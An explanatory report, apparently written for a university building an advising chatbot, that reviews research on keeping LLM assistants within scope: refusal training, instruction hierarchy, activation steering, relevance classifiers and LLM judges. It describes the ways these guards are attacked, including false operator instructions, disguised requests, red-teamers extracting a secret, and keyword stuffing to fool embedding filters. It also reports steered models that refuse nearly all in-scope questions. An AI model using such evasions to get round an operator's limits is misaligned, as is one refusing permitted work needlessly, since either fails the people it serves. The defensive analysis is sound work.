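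The in-scope tasks also differed between the two halves of the table, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A separate experiment varied the number of kinds of refused requests while keeping the in-scope task the same. Circuit breakers did relatively well with little variety, and supervised fine-tuning became much stronger as variety increased. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

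Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning and a probe unless the refused examples lack variety. They found circuit breakers hard to set up because small changes in training length could cause large swings in performance. Fine-tuning also improved the model's answers to in-scope requests, while circuit breakers left them about the same. But fine-tuning still missed nearly half of the unfamiliar requests in the six-kind experiment, so Calder shouldn't rely on it alone.

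Training can also teach fairly fine distinctions. The researchers got models to summarise news and refuse to summarise anything else, which is a little like an advising chatbot giving prerequisites but refusing to recommend a course. Most methods worked when the training data included examples of the forbidden summaries, so Calder's refused examples should include requests for course recommendations as well as recipes.

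The methods differed more under attack. The researchers tried seven attacks on Mistral, including false operator instructions, disguised text, an in-scope exchange before the off-topic request, and an automated search for wordings that worked. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning both resisted poorly. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between refusing attacks and accepting legitimate requests. The probe resisted attacks well but refused too many in-scope requests. None of the methods came close to stopping every attack.

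Fine-tuning and DPO mainly changed the models' representations near the end of the text, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. This may explain the result, since changes throughout the text could leave an attacker fewer ways around the training.

In *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues ran a smaller test with the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. They treated science and technology questions as in scope and other exam subjects as out of scope. Stricter prompts either did little or made the models worse at both kinds of question. Probes cut accuracy on out-of-scope questions to 5% or less, but in-scope accuracy fell by 6.5% for the 3B model and 18% for the 1B model. Yunis and colleagues also found that probes worked poorly with small models.

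Delcourt and colleagues did not test circuit breakers, and their fine-tuning experiment measured falling accuracy more than refusal. On the 1B model, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by over 5% in each out-of-scope subject and by under 1% in scope. For a student, a wrong answer is worse than a polite refusal. The 1B model began with only 33% accuracy on four-choice questions, not far above guessing, so these results are weak evidence about the larger models a university would use.

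### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Suppliers can train a model in the more general skill of following the operator when the operator and the user disagree. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. They instead trained the model to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, ranking the system prompt first, the user second, and text from tools such as search engines last. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. It notes that the original work trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts.

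OpenAI researchers have since trained a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, in a similar way. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks four sources of instructions: the model's supplier, the application's developer, the user, and tools. Calder's prompt would normally be at the developer level.

They define the ranking with sets of replies. Let B be the replies still allowed, starting with every possible reply, and let C be the replies that satisfy the next source's instructions. Working down from the most trusted source:

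New B = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap; otherwise B stays the same.

Suppose Calder forbids course recommendations and a student asks for an answer in Spanish. The model can satisfy both, so it should answer in Spanish without recommending a course. If the student asks which course to take, the model can't satisfy both and should follow Calder's rule.

The formula is less helpful for mixed messages. When the statistics student asks for both the drop deadline and the solutions, no permitted reply satisfies the whole request, so a literal reading of the formula lets the model ignore the deadline too. Calder's prompt still needs an instruction to answer the in-scope part.

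Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break each rule, tested them, and revised them using the results. GPT-5-Mini received a reward when it kept to the rule. To discourage needless refusals, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing these as a failure.

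Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. One test resembles the statistics student's request. The prompt contained the secret answer to a maths question, and the user tried to extract it, with hints allowed. In the version where the developer's instructions contained the secret, the model's success rate rose from 97% to 99%. There was little room for improvement, and the test measures how well the model keeps a secret, not whether it recognises an off-topic request.

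A harder test used 127 paid workers who could keep refining their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, the workers succeeded on 7.1%. A bounty, usually $510 per challenge, went to those who succeeded, which discouraged them from sharing methods. Calder's students don't have that reason to keep a successful wording secret.

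After training, the model's science and maths scores held steady, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. When the researchers trained the model without the harmless requests that looked forbidden, it resisted slightly more attacks but became much less helpful.

Training also changes which other defences are useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instructions after the user's message, much like the reminders Lei and colleagues tested, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of ability. For the trained model, small gains from such measures came with a greater loss of ability, and some of the measures made it less robust. Calder should therefore retest its reminders whenever it changes models.

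*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lack cases where the operator and the user give the model different tasks. Adding such cases improved results on four benchmarks. This may matter for advising assistants because a student who pastes in statistics problems is giving the model a new task and may not mention its rules.

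### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers as it runs, without changing its weights. It still requires access to an open model. Lei and colleagues tried it with three models and two of their imaginary assistants, one for banking and one for medical scheduling.

For each assistant, they wrote an opposite system prompt that told the model to refuse in-scope questions and accept off-topic ones. They ran 15 in-scope questions with both prompts, recorded the model's internal state each time, and added up the differences to get a direction. When a new message arrives, the software adds a multiple of this direction:

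New state = old state + α × direction

The researchers searched through the middle half of each model's layers, trying 13 values of α, to find the best setting.

| Model | Assistant | In-scope accepted (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Banking | 80.00 → 80.00 | 0.00 → 6.25 | 14.44 |
| | Medical | 77.14 → 64.71 | 0.00 → 39.06 | 11.84 |
| Phi-4 15B | Banking | 94.29 → 94.29 | 66.13 → 73.77 | 2.60 |
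| | Medical | 68.57 → 68.57 | 57.14 → 73.44 | 3.81 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Banking | 97.14 → 91.43 | 24.19 → 45.16 | 17.09 |
| | Medical | 94.29 → 94.29 | 4.76 → 17.46 | 9.84 |

Every score improved, but Ministral's banking assistant still answered almost all the disguised questions. The in-scope figures appear to come from about 35 questions per assistant, so one answer changes the rate by nearly three percentage points. If the researchers chose the best settings using the same questions they report results for, the reported gains are somewhat overstated.

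Ministral's best α was −2 for both assistants. This is odd because, by the researchers' definition, a negative value pushes the model towards the opposite prompt, and it raises doubts about what the direction represents. For Phi-4, an added reminder called Q-ground looks more promising. It raised the model's average score across all the assistants by 16.65 points and needed no search through layers.

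Steering every message in the same direction can also make a model refuse almost everything. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on models that take images as well as text. When they steered every message, refusals rose to 95% for out-of-scope questions and from zero to 97% for in-scope ones. They then trained a small additional model to avoid steering in-scope questions, which cut wrongful refusals to 0.5% and kept out-of-scope refusals at 95%.

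Steering can weaken safeguards unrelated to its purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a Qwen 14B model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple attacks raised it to 80%. Steering towards refusal may not have the same effect, but Calder would have to test this.

### When the rules or the facts change

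If Calder decides that its assistant should also discuss student housing, staff can edit the system prompt that afternoon. A model trained to refuse housing questions needs new examples, another training run and more tests, and until then it may keep refusing those questions even if the prompt allows them. Training therefore suits rules that rarely change, such as the ban on doing students' coursework.

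The computing can be cheap. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) used free online services to train Mistral 7B in about 11 hours to advise students on studying abroad. Good training examples are harder to get. Hosen used 2,274 conversations written by an older Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and checked their format but not whether they were accurate.

After training, the model's answers more closely resembled the artificial conversations, but they were less reliable. Another language model compared the two models' answers to 50 questions, with no indication of which model had written each one. It rated the original model's answer better on 46% of questions and the trained model's better on 18%, with the rest tied. Hosen then checked disputed claims against official sources and found four confident errors from the trained model on questions where the original made none.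 One was the claim that international students in Australia get access to Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months.

Hosen traced all four types of error to the training conversations. In a random sample of 40 training answers, 11 contained a clear factual error, though only one language model checked them. Hosen did not repeat the experiment with corrected examples, so the training method itself may also have contributed. Even accurate examples would go out of date when a deadline or fee changed. Calder would do better to train its model on when to refuse and have it take deadlines from the registrar's calendar, which staff can correct without retraining the model.

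## Classifiers that decide whether a question is relevant

Unlike training, a relevance classifier works with both open and closed models, and Calder can update it without changing the main model. A small classifier can't write a recipe or solve a statistics problem, so the worst it can do with an off-topic request is let it through to the main model.

Chua, Yee and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe the task as a function:

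F(S, U) → {0, 1}

S is the system prompt, which sets out the assistant's scope, and U is the user's message. An output of 1 means the message is off topic. In practice, a classifier usually computes a score p between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold t that the institution chooses:

F(S, U) = 1 if p ≥ t; otherwise 0.

Ask Calder would flag a message that scores 0.62 if the threshold t were 0.5, but not if t were 0.7. A higher threshold blocks fewer legitimate questions but also lets more off-topic ones through.

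### Five ways to compare a message with a scope

The simplest designs rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If s is the embedding of the system prompt and u the embedding of the message, their cosine similarity is:

cos(s, u) = (s · u) ÷ (‖s‖ × ‖u‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If s is (3, 4) and u is (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If u is (4, −3), the cosine is 0. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. A high cosine means the texts are alike, so this kind of classifier flags messages whose cosine is below its threshold.

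| Design | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Embeddings of the scope and the message | One cosine | A similarity score |
| Nearest neighbours | Embeddings of the message and some labelled examples | A search for the most similar examples | The label of those examples |
| Bi-encoder | The scope and the message as separate texts | A model embeds each text, and trained layers compare them | A probability that the message is off topic |
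| Cross-encoder | The scope and the message joined into one text | A trained model processes both together | A probability that the message is off topic |
| Language model as judge | Instructions, the scope and the message | A general model applies the written scope | A verdict, often with a confidence score |

Cosine similarity measures only how alike two texts are, and a student's question is not much like a description of an advising service. "What's the last day I can drop Chemistry 110?" may share no important word with that description. Nearest neighbours avoids this problem by comparing the student's question with example questions, but those few examples have to represent everything students might ask.

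Bi-encoders and cross-encoders learn from labelled pairs what makes a message relevant to a scope. A cross-encoder can connect "drop" in the message directly with "deadlines" in the scope, but it has to process the scope again with every message. With a bi-encoder, Calder could embed the scope once and reuse the embedding for every message.

### Training before any student has written in

A new chatbot has no real messages to learn from. This is a common problem at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where Chua and Khoo work, so they invented messages for training.

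The researchers first defined what counted as off topic and listed cases that might be difficult, such as very short messages. GPT-4o then wrote more than two million pairs, each with a system prompt and a user's message. The pairs covered many fields and writing styles, and included long messages and messages in several languages. Each system prompt was paired with both on-topic and off-topic messages to balance the labels. A typical off-topic pair might combine a system prompt for a healthcare assistant with a request for a Python program.

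They trained a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder on a small part of this data. For comparison, they tested versions of the simpler designs and two methods that used language models. One instructed the main model to refuse off-topic questions. The other used GPT-4o mini as a separate judge, without giving it any examples. They also tried ColBERT, a search model that scores how relevant one text is to another.

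The table gives the results on 17,201 pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OffTopicEval's score is also a harmonic mean.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
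| GPT-4o mini, instructions only | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| ColBERT, no extra training | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cross-encoder, no extra training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

Cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic messages, partly because of its threshold. It ranked messages fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, meaning it had an 89% chance of giving a random off-topic message a more suspicious score than a random on-topic one. A stricter threshold would have caught more off-topic messages but also raised more false alarms. The untrained cross-encoder instead flagged too many on-topic messages. Its precision of 0.53 is barely better than the 0.50 it would get by flagging every message in balanced data.

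The bi-encoder and the GPT-4o mini judge have the same F1 but make different mistakes. Because the labels are balanced, the figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of on-topic messages and the bi-encoder about 1%. At those rates, if Ask Calder received 4,950 legitimate messages in a month, the judge would turn away roughly 250 of them and the bi-encoder roughly 50.

On an NVIDIA Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, the trained bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair and the trained cross-encoder took 0.031. Either could process Calder's 5,000 monthly messages in under three minutes.

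There are reasons to be cautious about the near-perfect scores. The paper gives roughly 17,000 pairs as the size of both the data used for training and validation and the held-out test set, so it isn't clear how separate the two were. Tests on pairs written by other language models are reassuring. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder had a recall of 0.94 and the bi-encoder 0.90. (The paper gives the bi-encoder an F1 of 0.99 there, but its precision and recall work out at about 0.93.)

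The messages may also have been easy. GPT-4o caught 97% of the off-topic ones with only an instruction to refuse them, and the examples in the paper are mostly plain requests, unlike the disguised exam questions in OffTopicEval. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Lower recall on other people's data

Chua and colleagues also tested their classifiers on messages from four outside collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. They paired each message with a random system prompt from their own data because they reasoned that a request for something dangerous is off topic for almost any specialised assistant.

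| Outside collection | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Harmful messages specific to Singapore | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The cross-encoder did better than the bi-encoder on the synthetic messages but worse on all four outside collections. If Calder had chosen between them by their scores on synthetic data, it would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar messages.

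The paper doesn't explain why recall fell. The most likely reason is that the classifiers learned to recognize off-topic messages written by GPT-4o, which differ from jailbreaks written by people. The random pairing may also have produced some on-topic messages, such as a harmful medical question sent to a healthcare assistant. A relevance classifier should let that question through because it is on topic, even though it is harmful.

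JailbreakBench also contains harmless requests. Most of these would be off topic for a randomly chosen assistant, but the paper doesn't explain whether flagging them counted as correct. Its precision figures for JailbreakBench (0.76 for the cross-encoder and 0.84 for the bi-encoder) are therefore hard to interpret. In any case, Calder shouldn't treat a relevance classifier as a substitute for an attack detector, since a student can try to manipulate Ask Calder while staying on the subject of enrolment.

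### Adding in-scope words to an unrelated request

A student who wants a chilli recipe could pad the request with words about enrolment. This technique, called keyword stuffing, exploits the way a classifier reduces a whole message to one score.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for advising and one for cooking, with the scope at (1, 0) and the plain recipe request at (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0. If padding the request with advising words moves it to (1, 1), the similarity rises to 0.71, and at (2, 1) it is 0.89. A classifier that flags anything below 0.6 would let both padded messages through, although they still contain the whole recipe request. Real embedding models don't simply add up words, but extra words can have a similar effect.

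Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, measured this for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They had only 86 in-scope questions, and matched them with 86 off-topic ones. They built two filters:

- **A centroid filter** averages the embeddings of the in-scope questions and refuses any message whose cosine with that average is too low.
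- **A support vector machine (SVM)** uses both sets of questions to find the boundary that best separates them.

The researchers then put one to five randomly chosen export-control terms in front of each of 336 off-topic questions from a second collection. The paper appeared in March 2026.

| Embedding model | Centroid: refused with one added term (%) | Centroid: refused with five (%) | SVM: refused with one added term (%) | SVM: refused with five (%) |
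|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Gemma 2 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 51 |
| Japanese BERT | 71 | 58 | 96 | 64 |
| BGE-M3 | 71 | 29 | 97 | 70 |
| Sentence-BERT | 78 | 20 | 89 | 57 |
| Multilingual E5 | 55 | 9 | 98 | 68 |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter resists keyword stuffing better than the SVM, but on these 336 questions it did so only with the Gemma model. With each of the other four models, the SVM refused more messages at every level of padding. The Gemma model took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT on the researchers' laptop.

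Even the 100% score is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many legitimate questions the filters refused, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100%. The researchers suggest that added terms make a message less focused, which moves it away from the tight cluster of real questions. If they are right, the same filter might also refuse a genuine student who asks about a fee, a deadline and a prerequisite in one message.

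Their test of English messages has a similar gap. The Japanese BERT model refused all 34 off-topic questions in English, but the test included no in-scope ones, and the model might refuse those too. Calder would need to know whether it does before using such a filter on a page that applicants abroad can see.

Adding random terms is also a crude way to disguise a message. The statistics student's message is harder to classify because half of it really is in scope, so no single score is right for it. Calder's software could split such a message into separate requests and classify each one, although a bad split would create new mistakes.

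### A language model as judge

Using a language model as the classifier is the easiest design to set up, because the model can apply a written scope without any training examples. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check that works this way. The developer chooses a model, describes the scope in a few sentences and sets a confidence threshold. OpenAI's example is for an online shop, but Calder could adapt it.

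| Setting | OpenAI's example | Possible starting point for Ask Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | A model that Calder has tested on its own messages |
| Scope description | Customer support, covering orders, returns, shipping and products | Student advising, covering enrolment, course descriptions, prerequisites, deadlines, fees and published policy, as well as greetings and thanks |
| Confidence threshold | 0.7 | 0.7, to be adjusted after a trial |
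| Written explanation of each verdict | Off | On during testing, off afterwards |

The check returns a verdict, a confidence score and the threshold. In the documentation's sample result, the confidence is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7, but the message isn't flagged. The confidence therefore seems to apply to whichever verdict the judge gives, unlike the score p, which always measures how likely a message is to be off topic. The check flags a message only if the judge finds it off topic with a confidence of at least 0.7.

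The judge's decisions depend mostly on the scope description. If Calder left out greetings, the judge could reasonably flag "Hi, thanks for yesterday!" as unrelated to student advising. If Calder wrote only "questions about the university", the judge might accept a request to solve a graded statistics problem. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the check, so Calder would have to test a description to find out how well it works.

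A judge costs more and takes longer than a small classifier because it requires another call to a language model. OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check*, which documents a related guardrail for developer-written rules, reports that leaving out the written explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average without making detection worse. Because the judge is itself a language model reading the student's message, the student can try to manipulate it along with the main model.

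### Follow-ups that make no sense alone

After asking about Chemistry 110, a student types, "and the lab?" A person who had followed the conversation would know that the student was asking about dropping the lab. But F(S, U) takes only the system prompt and the latest message, and without the earlier conversation, the message could be about a chemistry course, a dog or a medical test.

Chua and colleagues included very short messages in their data but left multi-turn conversations to future work. OpenAI lists no setting for earlier turns in its off-topic check, but its custom check has one and includes up to ten turns by default. Calder could therefore write its scope rule as a custom check instead. OpenAI doesn't report how much the extra turns help with follow-up messages.

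Earlier turns can also mislead a classifier. Five sensible questions about chemistry might make an irrelevant sixth message look relevant, much as added keywords can. Lei and colleagues found that in-scope questions had a mild, similar effect on some main models, and a judge that reads the whole conversation could have the same weakness.

Alternatively, a language model could rewrite the follow-up as a complete question, such as "What is the last day to drop the Chemistry 110 lab?", for the classifier to check. Calder could use the same rewritten question for its document search, which also fails when a follow-up leaves out the details. But if the rewrite were wrong, both steps would use the wrong question.

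### Relevant questions that the assistant shouldn't answer

A student who asks whether to take Genetics or Organic Chemistry is asking about courses, so any of the five designs could correctly label the question as relevant. Ask Calder still shouldn't choose for the student, but a classifier with only two labels can't distinguish this question from relevant ones that Ask Calder can answer directly.

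Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGuard*, use three labels for messages to programming assistants:

- **Irrelevant** messages mention no programming language, tool, assignment or topic from the course, and don't ask for code or help with debugging.
- **Relevant and safe** messages are about the course and ask for an explanation, a short example or partial help.
- **Relevant and unsafe** messages are about the course but ask for complete answers to graded work, code that could do damage, or something else that the institution's integrity policy forbids.

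The researchers defined the unsafe category by identifying 20 kinds of forbidden request in the academic integrity rules of 18 course syllabuses from 12 universities. The statistics student's message belongs in this category because it asks for answers to graded work, even though it concerns a real course.

They then assembled 8,000 messages. The 3,000 irrelevant ones came from general collections of instructions, and the 3,000 safe ones from collections of programming tasks. They found no suitable collection of unsafe messages, so they had two language models without the usual safety training write 2,000, with 100 for each of the 20 kinds.

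Their classifier, PromptShield, is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Training on 6,000 of the messages took 37 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages whose labels people had checked.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.62 |
| LLaMA Guard, a general safety filter | 0.60 |
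| NeMo Guard, a general safety filter | 0.57 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa without this training | 0.23 |

PromptShield was the only method that learned from the training messages, which came from the same sources as the test messages. That training raised RoBERTa's score on this test from 0.23 to 0.93. PromptShield may not beat a judge by as much on messages from a real class, where Raihan and colleagues haven't yet tried it. The two judges are also old by now.

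The irrelevant messages were probably too easy to classify. To avoid mislabelling, the researchers removed any that contained programming terms, so a classifier could do well on this category just by looking for those terms. CodeGuard's definitions would also class a request for a chilli recipe that mentions Python as relevant and safe, because it refers to a course topic and asks for nothing forbidden. The paper reports one overall F1 rather than a score for each category, so it is impossible to tell how much the easy category raised it.

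The human check also found that 23 of the 250 messages in the unsafe category were acceptable requests. If the training messages contain a similar share of errors, PromptShield has learned to refuse some acceptable requests from students.

Calder could borrow the three labels and use different examples. Its unsafe category would contain requests for coursework answers and other people's records. A question about whether to take Genetics or Organic Chemistry doesn't belong in that category, because the student has done nothing wrong. A fourth label, "relevant, but needs an adviser", would let the software instruct the main model to give the facts without a recommendation.

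### Written rules with exceptions

Real policies contain more than a list of labels. Suppose Calder's rule is "Do not recommend courses", but Ask Calder may tell a student that their published degree plan requires a course. A classifier has to apply the rule and recognise when the exception holds.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 1,000 invented conversations in ten fields, including academic integrity. Each conversation came with three versions of a policy. The easiest contained about 16 separate rules. The next added exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest expressed all of this in the vocabulary of a fictional system, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas about safety.

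Each model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly right. One of the models, gpt-oss-safeguard, is built for this kind of work. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as an open-weight model that classifies text according to a policy the operator writes.

| Model | Policy given | Separate rules (%) | Exceptions and conditions (%) | Fictional system (%) |
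|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All at once | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | All at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These figures make the models look worse than they would be at Calder's task. A conversation typically broke five or six rules, and a model's list counted as wrong if it contained any error. A more forgiving measure takes the rules on which the model's list and the correct list disagreed as a share of all the rules on either list. By that measure, GPT-5.5's error rate was 10.3% for separate rules and 15.3% with exceptions and conditions. Calder's policy would be shorter, and a yes or no would often be enough. The correct lists may also contain errors, because language models voted on them and experts reviewed only a sample,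 agreeing with more than 90% of it.

The kinds of mistake matter more for Calder. With separate rules, models often matched a word in the conversation without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. With exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because of a single phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. For example, if a student wrote, "My friend says Genetics is required", a judge might apply Calder's exception even though the student's degree plan lists the course as optional.

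On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard's exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it was given one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also did better on these policies when it judged each rule separately. Someone has to organise the policy this way first, and each rule needs its own call to the model, but that seems worthwhile for a university with a few important rules.

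### Practising on borderline cases

Calder could also train a small classifier for each important rule. *BARRED*, a preprint by Mazza and Levi (2026) of Plurai, describes a way to do this without labelled messages.

Their method starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A language model lists the ways in which cases can differ, then writes cases close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Each case then goes through a debate of at most two rounds, in which one copy of the model, the advocate, always defends the intended label and two judges decide for themselves. If both judges agree with the label in the same round, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise the model rewrites the case using their objections, and drops it if it keeps failing.

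Mazza and Levi made 1,000 cases for each of four rules. Two were customer service rules, one on how to respond when a user keeps repeating a message and one against ever giving out employees' locations. The other two concerned whether a research plan followed its instructions and whether a text contained health advice. The table gives accuracy on the test sets that people put together.

| Classifier | Repeated messages (%) | Employee locations (%) | Research plans (%) | Health advice (%) |
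|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, no extra training | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the cases | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on the cases | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |

Training greatly improved the small models. However, GPT-5-mini equalled or beat the trained Qwen model on three of the four rules, so the claim that the small models consistently beat the best commercial ones is too strong. The trained models' advantage is clearest on the health advice rule, which is also the rule most like Calder's. It separates information, such as how a vaccine ingredient works, from advice, such as telling someone to get the vaccine. In one debate, a judge at first treated any health information as advice, then changed its verdict. Calder has to make the same distinction between giving the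 prerequisites for Organic Chemistry and telling a student to take it.

The debate seems essential. In a separate comparison, a classifier trained on checked cases was 85% accurate, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked cases. Having a single model criticise and revise its own cases didn't help, and the resulting accuracy was 53%. However, each experiment used one fairly simple rule, so BARRED doesn't show how well these classifiers would handle a policy with many exceptions.

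### Messages from real students

The GPT-4.1-nano classifier trained with BARRED was 99% accurate on invented examples of health advice and 89% accurate on real ones. For employee locations, it was 98% accurate on invented examples and 87% accurate on a set compiled by people. The invented test examples came from a separate run of a process similar to the one that produced the training examples, and people had checked their labels, but they still resembled the training examples more than the other test examples did. Calder should expect a similar drop when its assistant opens to students.

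Real students misspell course names, paste in whole emails, ask three things at once and say thank you. Chua and colleagues define an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the assistant's domain or scope, so "ok thanks!" counts as off topic. Calder can avoid flagging such messages by letting greetings and thanks through before the classifier runs.

A check for distress also has to run before the relevance classifier. A student who writes only that they are lonely has said nothing about enrolment, so an accurate classifier will flag the message as off topic.

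Long system prompts can also cause the classifier to miss topics, which is harder to notice. Chua and colleagues cut the texts for their bi-encoder to about 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If Calder used a much longer prompt, the classifier would not process the end of it, including any topics that appeared only there. A short, separate description of the scope is safer.

Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real messages once the assistant is running and using them to retrain the classifier. The agency has used its own off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024, and its user studies typically led to thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Calder's sample should include both flagged messages and messages that passed, because staff who review only the flagged ones will miss the off-topic requests that got through.

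## Limits on sources, answers and access to records

Relevance classifiers and trained models both make mistakes, but a university can limit the harm by controlling what the model reads, says and does. For example, no message can make Ask Calder reveal a roommate's grades if the software never gives it those grades.

Ordinary program code enforces some of these limits, applying the same rule every time. Others depend on judging what a text means, so they can fail in the same ways as a classifier. Most advising assistants use both kinds.

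### Carolina Guide's five stages

Torkian and Zhou built Carolina Guide to answer policy questions at the University of South Carolina. Staff in each department publish policy documents through a web portal. The software splits these into short passages, computes an embedding for each one, and leaves unpublished drafts out of the search. A question then goes through five stages:

1. An intent check works out which department the question concerns. Before any search, it refuses requests for course recommendations, guesses about future decisions, or personal information, and it can suggest a permitted rewording of some out-of-scope questions.
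2. A search compares the question with the published passages, finds up to 20 candidates and keeps ten.
3. A language model drafts an answer from those passages and marks the ones it used.
4. A policy check looks for forbidden content in the draft. It corrects minor violations and replaces the draft with a standard refusal if it finds a serious one.
5. The software adds the title and section of each source, then sends the answer.

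The search picks its ten passages one at a time, so that they don't all repeat the same paragraph. At each step it takes the passage with the highest score:

Score = 0.7 × similarity to the question − 0.3 × similarity to the closest passage already picked

With this method, the search found a relevant passage for 89 of 90 test questions, compared with 87 when it ranked passages by similarity alone. A difference of two questions could easily be chance.

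The citations are the part of the system that depends least on the model's judgement. The software copies each title from the university's database, so the model can't invent a document, and the researchers found no invented sources in their tests. The intent check and the policy check are less certain because both have to interpret what someone wrote. Only the parts that run as fixed code are deterministic, although Torkian and Zhou describe the whole design that way.

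Carolina Guide also has no access to student records. It can explain the withdrawal policy, but it can't look up whether a student has enrolled in Chemistry 110. Its design keeps personal information in students' messages from reaching an outside company's model. Calder could copy this arrangement for its public admissions page, where nobody signs in and the assistant doesn't need access to records.

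### When the search finds nothing similar

An assistant that answers only from Calder's policy documents can refuse a request for a chilli recipe simply because the documents don't contain one. Carolina Guide ignores any passage whose similarity to the question is below 0.15. If no passage reaches that threshold, it refuses to answer and refers the student to a human adviser.

Torkian and Zhou chose the 0.15 threshold by trying different values on a set of development questions. A higher threshold would remove more irrelevant passages but also reject more policy questions that students word unusually.

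The chosen threshold is quite permissive. A university adviser rated the ten passages that the search kept at this threshold for each of the 90 test questions, and on average only about 1.2 of the ten were relevant. The model can ignore the irrelevant passages, but an off-topic question that only slightly resembles some policy can avoid a refusal. For example, a recipe request might match a rule about cooking in student housing.

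Even for legitimate questions, a relevant passage may give only part of the answer. The adviser rated a passage "highly relevant", the top rating, for only 12 of the 90 questions. The researchers say this is because few passages answer a question fully.

A threshold can also have no effect. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe JAMN Bot in *Unjamming Deferrals*. It is a prototype from MacEwan University in Canada that answers questions about postponing exams. They designed it to decline when the search returns nothing relevant, and set the similarity threshold at 0.3. But the lowest similarity they observed was 0.505, so the threshold never removed a passage. JAMN Bot had only ten passages to search, and it gave the model six of them for every question that reached the search.

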